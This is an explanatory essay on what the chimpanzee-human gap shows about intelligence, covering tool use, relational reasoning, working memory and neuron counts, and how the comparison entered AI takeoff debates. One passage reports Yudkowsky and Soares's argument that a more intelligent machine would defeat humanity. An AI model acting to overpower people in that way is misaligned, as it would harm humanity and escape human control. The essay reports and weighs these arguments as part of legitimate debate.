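# The comparison between chimpanzees and humans, and what it shows about other kinds of intelligence

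## What the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is meant to show

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. They use tools, live in groups and learn from one another, but no population of either species has farmed, smelted metal or kept accounts. Psychologists and philosophers use this contrast to ask what human intelligence consists of. Since 2008, it has also been used often in debates about artificial intelligence, because it is the closest known case of two related species with vastly different power over the world.

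The argument is that chimpanzees build no factories and more time would not help them, so they must lack the kind of mind that building factories requires. A rival explanation is that human technology came from a very long history of people learning from one another, and that a human cut off from that history would not build a factory either. If so, the fact that chimpanzees build no factories doesn't show that more time would not help them, or that they lack a kind of mind.

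### The two species

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since then, and living chimpanzees are cousins of humans, not their ancestors.

The most obvious difference between chimpanzee and human brains is size. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give a mean brain volume of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for people today, a ratio of about 3.3. The two brains are alike in gross anatomy, as *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* notes, apart from a few new features in how the human brain is organised. But brain size is a poor guide to technology. The first makers of stone tools, more than 2.8 million years ago, were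 probably australopiths, early relatives of humans whose brains were only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo sapiens* of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, averaged 1,499 millilitres on Tattersall and colleagues' figures, more than people today, who have industrial technology.

Chimpanzees are capable toolmakers. At Gombe in Tanzania, they push thin plant probes into termite mounds, wait for the soldier termites to bite, and pull the termites out to eat. Pascual-Garrido, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering skills in the manufacture of tools by wild chimpanzees*, measured the bending resistance of 544 samples from 26 local plant species. Probes from the species that chimpanzees use were 51% less rigid than probes from the species they ignore. Flexible probes suit the task because the tunnels twist and a stiff probe jams. The tests show that chimpanzees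 choose suitable plants, but not whether each animal understands flexibility or has simply learned from its mother which plants to use. Young chimpanzees learn termite fishing mainly by watching their mothers and maternal relatives.

Some chimpanzees use tools in sequence. *Chimpanzees employ context-specific behavioral strategies within fission–fusion societies* describes how those in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, puncture an underground nest with a rigid stick and then fish in it with a flexible, brush-tipped probe. Other populations crack nuts with stones. But Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Impacted Bones*, report no record of any living non-human primate making and then using a sharp-edged tool in the wild.

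Humans developed farming, cities, writing and powered factories late in their history. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives rough dates of 12,000 years ago for farming, 9,000 for the earliest known city and perhaps 5,000 for writing. Powered factories arrived in the eighteenth century. Humans have therefore farmed for the last 4% of the species' history and had powered factories for less than a thousandth of it.

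The quick version of the argument has a problem, because the absence of a technology in a population is weak evidence about what its members could learn. Twenty thousand years ago no human had built a factory either, and an observer who concluded from this that humans lacked the right kind of mind would have been wrong.

### What a factory requires

Take about the simplest factory there is, a brickworks with a dozen workers. Clay goes in, bricks come out, and somebody sells them.

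| Requirement | In the brickworks | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Nested goals | Selling bricks in autumn means firing them in summer, which means stacking wood to dry the year before | The individual mind |
| Measurement | Every mould has the same size, with an allowance for the shrinking of the clay | The mind compares amounts; a society supplies common units |
| Causal knowledge | Damp bricks burst in the kiln because the water in them turns to steam | The mind grasps the cause; a society hands the knowledge down |
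| Records | Orders, wages, the pit that gave bad clay | A society, provided its members can read marks as standing for things |
| Teaching | An old hand shows a newcomer how to judge heat by the colour of the glow | Both: one mind able to learn, and a custom of showing |
| Division of labour | Diggers, moulders, stokers and carters each do one job | A society |
| Hands | Workers cut, lift, press and stack | The body |
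| Surplus food | Farmers feed people who grow nothing | A society and its land |

Only the nesting of goals happens entirely within one mind, and even then a written plan can keep track of many of the goals. Hands have nothing to do with thought, but without them a dolphin with an engineer's mind couldn't build a kiln. Chimpanzees have hands, though Hurwitz and colleagues note that primates usually hold cutting tools between the pad of one digit and the side of another, whereas humans press pad to pad.

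*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point. He argues that a nuclear power station draws on so many fields unfamiliar to any animal's ancestors that only a general mind could master them all. His argument concerns only the mind, which is one item on the list. A brickworks, however, needs every item at once, and a population that lacks any one of them can't build it. A better test of the mind would be to give an ape everything else (the food, the tools, a patient teacher) and see how far it gets.

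### Kind, degree and culture

A *cognitive architecture* is the fixed organisation of a mind: what it can represent, how it learns and remembers, and how its parts work together. Two minds differ in *kind* when one can form thoughts that the other cannot, however long it tries. They differ in *degree* when one has more of an ability that both have, such as memory or speed of learning.

The distinction between a difference of degree and a difference of kind is easy to see in machines. A very slow computer will eventually put a list of names in alphabetical order, but a simple pocket calculator never will, because nothing in it can represent a name. The distinction is harder to draw between minds, since a difference of degree can produce results that look like a difference of kind. If a plan has five steps that an animal must hold in mind together, one that can hold only three will fail every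 time. It may succeed if it has some way to store the other two outside its head, but this would not help an animal that cannot represent a future step at all.

The rival explanation is based on culture. *Social learning* is learning from what others do or say, instead of by one's own trial and error. *Cumulative culture* is socially learned knowledge that improves over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to account for the disparity between human cultures and those of other animals. The usual image for the process is a ratchet, because a useful change tends to stay once it has spread, and the next improvement starts from there. Researchers dispute whether any other animal has cumulative culture. In the encyclopedia's judgement, the candidate cases,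 including chimpanzee tool use, typically lack sustained growth in complexity.

The cultural explanation still depends on the mind, because a population accumulates knowledge only if its members can absorb what the last generation knew, and that ability is part of a cognitive architecture. Defenders of the two explanations can agree on this. They disagree about how much the individual mind has to contribute before knowledge starts to accumulate, and about whether chimpanzees fall a little short of what is required or lack the necessary parts of the architecture.

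### Three kinds of time

"More time would not help" is the step that carries the argument, and it has at least three readings.

*Thinking time* is time within one life. A chimpanzee that stayed healthy for a million years, with the memory and curiosity it has now, could try many things with sticks and stones, but it would keep only what one chimpanzee can remember. Fast hardware gives a mind more of this kind of time. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines minds running a million times faster than a human's, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. A chimpanzee sped up by the same factor would get a million years of thinking time in one calendar year.

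*Cultural time* is time over generations with the genes unchanged. At about 25 years per generation, a million years gives chimpanzees some 40,000 generations in which to learn from their elders and improve on what they learn. This never happens in nature, because genes change over so long a period, but the two explanations disagree most directly on this reading. If human technology is mainly a matter of accumulated culture, chimpanzees might achieve a great deal in that time, given enough animals, enough contact between them and good enough copying. But if they cannot form the thoughts in question, every generation would fail.

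Over *evolutionary time*, the genes can change as well. The premise as stated is then false, because the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had no factories, and six million years later some of its descendants do. But this doesn't show that chimpanzees as they are needed only more time. The brain more than tripled in volume in the human lineage over that period, and allowing the genes to change means accepting that the mind had to change too.

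People switch between these readings without noticing. The same commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* asks whether there might by now be a chimpanzee equivalent of cities if our ancestors had never branched off. This is a bold conjecture about social learning in apes if the change happens over cultural time, but over evolutionary time it means little more than that some other ape might have evolved as our ancestors did.

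### Three questions in one

The comparison also runs together three questions whose answers are largely independent.

The comparison raises three questions. The first is why apes lack technology, which experiments, fossils and field studies can help answer. The second is whether a mind built differently from a human one could have technology. The failure of one such mind is little evidence about what is possible. Chimpanzees show that a brain can closely resemble ours without leading to factories, but not that only a brain like ours could lead to them. The third is whether a similar gap could open between humans and some more capable machine. Even a complete account of the apes would not answer this, because a lineage may be able to take the step from ape to human only once.

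People can agree on why humans surpassed chimpanzees and still disagree about AI, as two commenters in the LessWrong discussion do. Both attribute the human advantage to the accumulation of knowledge. One concludes that AI will probably go far beyond humans, since language models already absorb more text than any person could read. The other concludes that nothing can surpass humans the way humans surpassed chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or does not, and one that does can only get faster at it.

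The post that opened the discussion raises a further doubt about the step upwards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards fairly often kill them. If greater intelligence reliably brought dominance, we would expect to see that pattern among other animals, but the author knows of no such pattern. Human dominance over other species is a single case, so it is hard to tell whether it came from intelligence in general or from something that only humans have.

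### How the comparison entered the debate about AI

The comparison entered the AI debate through a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The posts were about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability, and especially about how abrupt it would be. Robin Hanson, an economist, listed humans displacing chimpanzees alongside farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. Yudkowsky gave the case special weight. On 24 November 2008 he guessed that a cascade of changes had separated the two lineages, each making the next more likely. On 2 December he wrote that the gap "lightly suggests" a *threshold*, a point past which a small change in ability produces a large change in outcome. He wrote "lightly" because several million years leave room for many separate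 changes.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in a live debate in 2011, but neither persuaded the other. Hanson doubted that architecture explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans and pointed to a working social order instead. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, nobody can raise chimpanzees to be scientists. Hanson answered that most animals lack the social instincts to be raised for any role in human society, and that a laboratory has plenty of jobs that need little intelligence.

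In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky in a later exchange again depended largely on the chimpanzee comparison. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas companies constantly select AI systems for usefulness. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) called the analogy deceptive, partly because the large increase in human power did not come soon after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

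By 2025 the comparison had a second use. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human dominance over other species to argue that a more intelligent machine would defeat us. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives their example of the orangutan, whose forests people clear without any ill will towards it. This argument is about power and does not require a sudden jump, as Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's online supplement.

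The supplement also keeps the older use of the comparison. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans have no special "engineering" module and run "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". Their case for a threshold therefore starts from a difference of degree in the brain, whereas the argument about factories, taken alone, concludes that there is a difference of kind. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they add that someone looking only at the brains would struggle to tell which society was going to walk on the moon. They suggest that communication, the grasp of abstract concepts or a mixture of many factors may have carried our ancestors over the threshold, but say that nobody knows.

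## The view that apes lack a kind of thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky came closer to claiming a difference in kind than he and Soares do in their later book. He wrote that no number of chimpanzees could equal the intellectual output of one human. He attributed most of the gap to better algorithms, the procedures that a brain runs, and little of it to brain size. He also thought that chimpanzees cannot represent some human concepts, such as the number thirty-seven.

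### Why more chimpanzees would not help

The remark about numbers of chimpanzees belongs to his argument with Hanson. Hanson pictured an economy of scanned human brains running on computers, in which anyone with more hardware could have more workers almost at once. Yudkowsky answered that the same hardware could run faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones instead, and that any of these would bring more. His informal ranking was:

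quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky ranks speed above quantity because much work has to happen in order. A hundred people working for one year cannot do everything that ten people can do in ten years. Similarly, a fast processor can imitate several slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse is not always possible. He ranks size above quantity because the parts of one brain share information far more freely than separate brains do. He expects that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would do no better on most intellectual problems, though he admits to "considerable handwaving" here. He ranks quality highest partly because, in areas where programs are visibly improving, new software on a ten-year-old machine usually beats ten-year-old software on a new machine. Chess is his clearest example.

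Yudkowsky also gives a human example, a 1999 chess game played over the internet between the champion Garry Kasparov and a "World Team", with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human minds combine badly, but adds that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence. The team also played far better than its strongest individual members, which counts against Yudkowsky's reading. A group can play better than any of its members, at least when they can all already play chess. Voters who could not learn the rules would have added nothing, and the claim about chimpanzees depends on chimpanzees being like those voters.

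Later in the same report, Yudkowsky gives the million-year argument to an imagined speaker in a chain of points and counterpoints. If brain-computer interfaces let chimpanzees transfer skills directly to one another, the speaker argues, they would probably still never understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, "even in a million years". The thought experiment removes the usual obstacle to animal culture, low *copying fidelity* (the probability that a skill passes correctly from one individual to the next). The speaker concludes that communication and individual intelligence are both necessary. The next speaker grants this but replies that no single human brain discovers electricity either, and that speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries.

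Both voices can be right. If technology depends on the two factors as the area of a field depends on its length and width, it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, and no amount of one can make up for a complete lack of the other. So the million-year argument refutes only the claim that good communication would have been enough by itself. Yudkowsky also says only "probably" and offers no experiment to support the argument, so it remains an intuition unless somebody can say what the chimpanzees are missing.

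### Relations between relations

The most detailed proposal comes from comparative psychology. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that a form of *relational reasoning* separates humans from every other living species. Relational reasoning is reasoning about how things are related, not only about how they look. They credit animals with a good deal of this reasoning. A baboon can represent that one female dominates another, and could just as easily represent the reverse. A crow can learn to choose between two objects by their order in a series. Animals can perceive these relations, or build them up from things they have perceived.

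On this account, only humans reinterpret such relations in terms of roles and of relations between relations. Preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the two pairs look nothing alike. People also understand that "grandmother of" is "mother of" applied to a parent. This requires representing a role, such as mother or lover, separately from whoever fills it. Penn and colleagues think this ability is necessary, but not sufficient, for grammar, analogy, the idea of an unseen physical cause and the idea that other people have beliefs.

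Much of their article takes apart tests that animals seem to pass. In one common task, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. Success looks like a grasp of sameness, but a cruder measure would do. The variety in a display can be written as its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the items that are of type i. A display of identical items scores 0 however many there are. Sixteen different items score 4, and two different items score 1. An animal that registers only the amount of variety should therefore do well with sixteen items and poorly with two, and only on the trials where the items differ. Two baboons did exactly that. When the experimenters cut the sample from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials and kept their score on the "same" trials, while two human subjects hardly changed.

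The result is less clear for chimpanzees, because some pass the task with only two items. Penn and colleagues reply that two different items still have more variety than two identical ones (1 versus 0), so a chimpanzee that is more sensitive to variety could pass without any concept of sameness. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it leaves open whether chimpanzees have the concept.

The evidence on tools bears on apes more directly. Povinelli's group gave seven chimpanzees a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a trap in its floor. Three learned as adults to push the food away from the trap. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the trap faced upwards and could catch nothing, none of the chimpanzees treated it differently. This is weaker evidence that they misunderstood the trap than it seems, because they had no reason to stop avoiding a harmless hole. A later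 version that let ten great apes pull the food as well as push it provides stronger evidence. Three learned to avoid the trap by pulling, after an average of 44 trials, but all three failed when they could only push. They had learned a movement that worked and did not apply the principle to another movement.

Penn and colleagues also deny that language or culture alone made the difference. They cite a man with severe aphasia who could neither produce nor understand sentences, but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs. He had spoken normally for most of his life, though, so his case shows only that such thinking can survive without sentences, not whether it could have developed without them. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, one of the commentaries published with the article, suggests that symbols outside the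 head may have produced the gap. Penn and colleagues accept that language reshapes a human mind as it grows up, but ask why it doesn't reshape other kinds of minds as much, given that several animals have had years of training with symbols.

### Running out of steps

A second account attributes the difference to humans' larger working memory and does not require a new kind of representation. In *Working Memory*, Read (2008) argues that chimpanzees can work with two concepts at a time, or three at most, citing evidence such as nut cracking and the pace of mental development. He concludes that they lack the capacity for *recursion*, the application of a rule to its own result. "Mother of the mother of" is recursive, and so is a plan that contains another plan. A mind has to keep its place in the outer plan while it carries out the inner one, and each further level takes up more memory.

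Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) suggest a way to connect this with the account of Penn and colleagues. They propose that all relational reasoning depends on binding items to positions in working memory, such as "Abe" to the first position in "taller than" and "Bill" to the second. Penn and colleagues agree, but they think many animals can do this, and they expect the difference to appear only in reasoning about relations between relations.

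There is little direct evidence on memory. Marín Manrique, Read and Walker (2024), in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*, acknowledge that researchers disagree about how the working memory of great apes compares with that of humans. Part of the historical evidence is also circular. Read infers from the stone tools of early humans that their working memory grew, and Read and van der Leeuw (2008), in *Biology is only part of the story …*, similarly link the history of artefacts to the growth of mental capacity. Tools can be evidence of memory, but if they are the only evidence that it grew, that growth cannot be used to explain the tools.

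Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, reach a similar view by studying culture. They conclude that cumulative change and high copying fidelity both occur outside human culture, so neither is likely to explain why human culture is so powerful. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions one of the discoveries behind this view, that humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the claim that other animals have cumulative culture is contested. Morgan and Feldman think only humans have *open-ended culture*, which is cumulative culture that keeps growing instead of stopping at a limit. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* contrasts animal cultures, which affect a few behaviours such as courtship and feeding, with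 human cultures, which keep spreading into new activities.

Difficulty with long sequences and subgoals could limit how much a culture can ever discover. A *subgoal* is something an animal does only for the sake of a later step. Suppose that a species has ten basic actions and can plan no more than three in a row. It then has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible procedures. Once the population has found the useful ones, later generations can repeat them but have nothing left to discover. A species with no fixed limit on the number of steps never runs out of new procedures to try.

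The chimpanzees of the Goualougo Triangle, who open a nest with one tool and fish in it with another, manage a short sequence with a subgoal. Apes can therefore have subgoals, and their limit must be on the number of steps they can manage. Individuals can also get past a limit on steps without any change in their minds, because a finished object spares them the steps of making it. Someone who picks up a ready-made rope can treat it as one item and need not plan the twisting of the fibres. A culture that leaves useful objects lying about may therefore develop procedures that none of its members could plan from the beginning.

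### The argument step by step

Put together, these accounts give the argument about factories the following form:

1. Building a factory requires somebody to have thoughts of a certain kind, such as a plan nested inside other plans or the idea of an unseen cause.
2. No chimpanzee can form thoughts of that kind.
3. If no individual can form a thought, no number of individuals in communication can form it either.
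4. More time, with the genes unchanged, brings more attempts but no new kind of thought.
5. Therefore no amount of time would give chimpanzees a factory.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first is less obvious than it looks, because many people in a factory get by without the thoughts in question. A stoker can leave bricks to dry because the last stoker did, and never learn why damp ones burst. The premise requires that somebody once worked this out, but perhaps nobody did. Brickmakers may have tried various things, kept what broke fewer bricks, and passed on the habit. The cultural explanation is about how far such trial and error can go, so a defender of the first premise cannot simply assume that it does not go far.

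The third premise is true almost by definition if apes lack a kind of representation. A thousand pocket calculators wired together still cannot put names in alphabetical order. The premise is much less certain if apes lack memory, because one animal might remember the part of a task that another has no room for, and the World Team did play better chess than any of its members. Yudkowsky's ranking does not settle the question. He has reasons for thinking that adding minds is usually inefficient, but an inefficient method can still work over a million years.

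Time is easier to deal with. Let p be the chance that one chimpanzee, in one lifetime, has a particular idea. The chance that at least one of n chimpanzees has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A steady population of 200,000 chimpanzees would produce about 8 billion lives in the 40,000 generations of a million years. If each chimpanzee has a one-in-a-billion chance of having the idea, the probability that at least one will have it is above 99.9%. If the chance is zero, no number of lives will produce the idea. The dispute about time therefore depends on whether the chance is tiny or zero, and no one can determine that by watching wild chimpanzees for a century. Even if the chance is only tiny, this calculation overstates what time can do, because a factory takes many ideas and each has to survive until the next arrives.

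Being unable to represent a goal also removes the reason to work toward it. A chimpanzee that trims a better termite probe eats more termites that afternoon, so it has a reason to keep the improvement. But stacking wood for next year's kiln brings no benefit until the kiln works. An animal that cannot think of the kiln has no reason to go on stacking, so each generation starts over. More time helps such an animal only when each step is immediately useful.

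Yudkowsky's own illustration supports the fourth premise and weakens the first. He imagines an immortal human who never gets bored, has an endless paper tape, and cannot grasp linear algebra. By following simple rules, this person could carry out by hand every step of a computer simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. The person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because their brain would contain nothing suited to thinking about it, but the tape would contain correct linear algebra. Time and a good enough procedure would have produced the result without the understanding, and the argument about factories is also about a result, one that chimpanzees lack. However, somebody must supply the procedure, and the example doesn't show that chimpanzees could find or follow one.

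The argument most often assumes what it should prove at the second premise. Someone notices that chimpanzees have no factories, concludes that they cannot think the necessary thoughts, and then uses that conclusion to explain why they have no factories. The same reasoning would imply that humans 20,000 years ago could not think those thoughts either. "Cannot represent" has to mean that no upbringing or help would make the thought possible, and that claim needs evidence other than the absence of factories.

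### Absent or only weak

The view is most open to attack where it infers that apes entirely lack a human ability because they do not display it. They may have a weak form of it that the tests fail to bring out. The psychologist Edward Wasserman made this point in a commentary on *Darwin's mistake* by describing creatures that move clumsily, cannot speak, can barely sense the world and give no sign of higher-order reasoning. He wrote that they might be newly hatched pigeons or newborn humans. He asked whether animals would do better if they had the experiences through which children come to reason about relations.

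Penn and colleagues answer that the animals often fail in the particular way a simpler mechanism predicts, so the evidence is more than an absence of good results. One example is the baboons that performed at chance with two different icons. Another is a study of wild baboons that heard recordings made to sound as if a low-ranking female had defeated a higher-ranking one. The baboons looked longer when the two females came from different families, which some researchers took as a sign that baboons picture their whole society as a hierarchy. But the baboons paid as much attention when the two females were close in rank as when they were far apart. If they had the whole hierarchy in mind, the larger upset should have surprised them more.

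This is good evidence of what those baboons were doing but weaker evidence of what they could have done, because people also use shortcuts when shortcuts are enough. Wasserman complained that proponents of this view had described no test an animal could pass to prove them wrong, and they responded with a list of experiments. In one, an ape would see a marker in a small tray and look for food at the matching place in a large sandbox. It would train on five of ten positions along a line and then be tested on the other five. If it could then solve a two-dimensional version at the first attempt, they would accept that it was reasoning about higher-order spatial relations. In another experiment, animals would solve picture puzzles like those in intelligence tests. They predict that many species will solve puzzles with no relation to work out, some may solve puzzles with one relation, and none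 will solve puzzles with two.

The last prediction is easy to test, but it also fits their critics' view. A line between one relation and two looks like a limit on load, as Read proposes, and a limit on load is a difference of degree. Wasserman noticed something similar in their original article, where they say that human and animal minds differ in kind and also in how closely they approximate a symbol system. He asked whether they could claim both. They answered yes, because differences of degree in the machinery can produce different kinds of reasoning.

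That answer is coherent, and it is a smaller concession than it seems. A mind that can hold only one relation will never, unaided, have a thought that needs three, so p is zero for all practical purposes. A difference of degree can also be large. In *why are we so odd?!*, Penn (2011) quotes Darwin's view that the gap would remain "immense" even if apes had been improved as much as dogs have been since they were wolves. The weaker claim also fits what everyone accepts about evolution. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on traits found only in humans, Thomas Suddendorf points out that the gap looks sharp because all the closely related hominids have died out. He calls it premature to trace the gap to a single trait. Penn and colleagues agree about the extinct relatives, and say that there would be no significant gap if every species that ever lived were still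 alive.

A weak ability and an absent one should lead to different results when chimpanzees are given help. If they have a little of the ability, then symbols, scale models and patient teaching should help them do more than they can alone, and they should be able to apply what they learn to new materials. If they have none of it, the same help should produce only new habits that fail when the materials change.

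## The view that humans have more of the same intelligence

Some researchers think that apes have all the components of human thought but less mental capacity. In their view, humans developed language, mathematics and engineering because they have more of that capacity. They rely partly on counts of the cells in different brains and partly on comparisons of how fast different species learn.

### Counting neurons

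The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent devised a way to count brain cells by breaking brain tissue into a suspension of loose nuclei. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel reports an average of 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

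Her subtitle calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". This means that a primate brain grows almost in proportion to its number of neurons, and that the human brain follows the same rule as a monkey's. If M is the mass of the brain and N its number of neurons, the rules for two groups of mammals are roughly:

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 11 times heavier, but a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times heavier, because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous. The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram brain, close to the 86 billion counted in human brains. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) extend the primate rule to two great apes in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling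 Rules*.

The chimpanzee figures are less certain. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* gives 3.7 billion neurons for one half of one animal's neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Doubling that gives about 7.4 billion. The primate rule predicts about 27 billion neurons for a whole chimpanzee brain of 400 grams.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
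|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 405 ml | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 27 billion (calculated) | 86 billion (counted) | 3.2 |
| Neurons in the cortex | about 7.4 billion (half of one brain, doubled) | 16 billion (counted) | 2.2 |

The number of neurons in the cortex is probably a better guide to intelligence than the number in the whole brain. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

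The well-known human figures are also uncertain. The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains. Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, and Goriely finds no good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure. Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. On these estimates, humans have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as the one chimpanzee in the comparison.

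A count of neurons also doesn't show how they connect. Anatomists disagree even about the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain usually associated with planning. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found about 8% of cortical neurons there in both humans and other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites older measurements that put the region at nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. Both could be right, because the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of the cortex itself. At a finer scale, *The evolution of neuron types and cortical histology in apes and humans* (2007) reports differences between species in many regions, including the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. A brain can therefore have the number of neurons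 expected of a primate and still work differently. Herculano-Houzel accepts this and expects such rearrangements to matter as well as the number of neurons.

### What extra capacity might explain

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make the psychological case for this view. They use *information capacity* to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They trace the human increase to genetic changes that gave the cortex more neurons. They oppose what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit human thought to one special ability such as grammar, reading other minds or reasoning about relations between relations. They point out that each of these theories picks a different ability, and that none explains why humans also do better at tasks that involve no such ability.

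In one of those tasks, an animal sees three wooden objects and gets food if it tips over the one that differs from the other two. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Memory tests give a similar ranking. When participants had to tap a series of locations in order, baboons were reliably above chance with three or four locations and humans with up to six.

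Cantlon and Piantadosi also argue that apes partly succeed at skills supposedly unique to humans and fail as the mental load grows. In one study of imitation, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned the third. If the animals had no capacity for imitation, they should have failed at the first stage too.

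The learning speeds are harder to interpret, because a difference of kind would also produce a large difference in speed. A child who already has the concept "odd one out" only needs to discover that the game uses it, whereas an animal without the concept has to build up a habit from hundreds of rewards. Children may also have played similar games and may have words for what they see. A better test would keep the relation the same and vary only the number of items. Animals that lack capacity should do worse as items are added, while animals that lack the concept should fail even with few items. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

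### How a little more memory can look like a new ability

An animal with too little memory for a task, like the one faced with a five-step plan, fails every time and seems to lack the idea altogether. The same can happen with patterns. Suppose a learner sees two neighbouring letters at a time and counts the pairs without recording the order in which they appear. It can never tell ABAAB from AABAB, because both contain AB twice, BA once and AA once. With room for three letters it can, because only ABAAB contains BAA. The extra memory lets the learner succeed at a task it always failed before, although it still works in the same way.

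Cantlon and Piantadosi use the simpler case of ABAB, where nobody can see the repetition before the fourth letter. They also ran a computer model that compared sequences with the shortest programs able to produce them. A sequence has a pattern when the program is shorter than the sequence. Very short sequences generally have no shorter program, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns began to appear once the model could hold more than four or five items. Analogies have the same requirement, since "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children start to handle rules about four items between the ages of three and five, and that other primates typically never do. Elsewhere, though, they say children can explicitly represent such four-part relations at age 11, so it is unclear when the change occurs.

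Proponents of this view also cite a theorem about computers. For an input of length n, a machine with less than about log(log n) memory can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It cannot check whether arbitrarily long runs of a's are followed by equally many b's, because that requires counting. The theorem is a good illustration, but it does not separate humans from apes, because it concerns memory that grows with the input, and no brain's memory grows without limit. People, too, get lost after two levels of embedding, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

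One experiment with chimpanzees is hard to reconcile with a four-item limit. The animals saw numerals flash briefly on a screen and then had to touch their locations in order. After a year of practice, they were generally within the human range with five items, and with six they scored 65% against 80% for humans. Animals that can remember five locations should have room for ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees do much worse on most other memory tasks, such as finding matching pairs of cards. But if chimpanzees can remember five locations and still can't compare four things, something besides the number of items they can hold in memory must matter.

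Memory may also fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed number of items. If an animal keeps each item with probability r, it keeps all k items with probability rᵏ. At r = 0.9 it keeps five items 59% of the time, and at r = 0.5 only 3% of the time. With twenty items, the figures are 12% and about one in a million. A modest difference in r therefore makes a very large difference on long tasks. But the weaker animal's chance is never zero, so more time could help it, provided it can recognise and keep a success.

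### Why evolution took so long

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that capacity alone could not have made the difference. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly under strong pressure. If making an australopith's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, he reasoned, the change would have taken far less time than it did. This is one reason he attributed most of the gap to better algorithms. His later account with Soares is closer to the capacity view.

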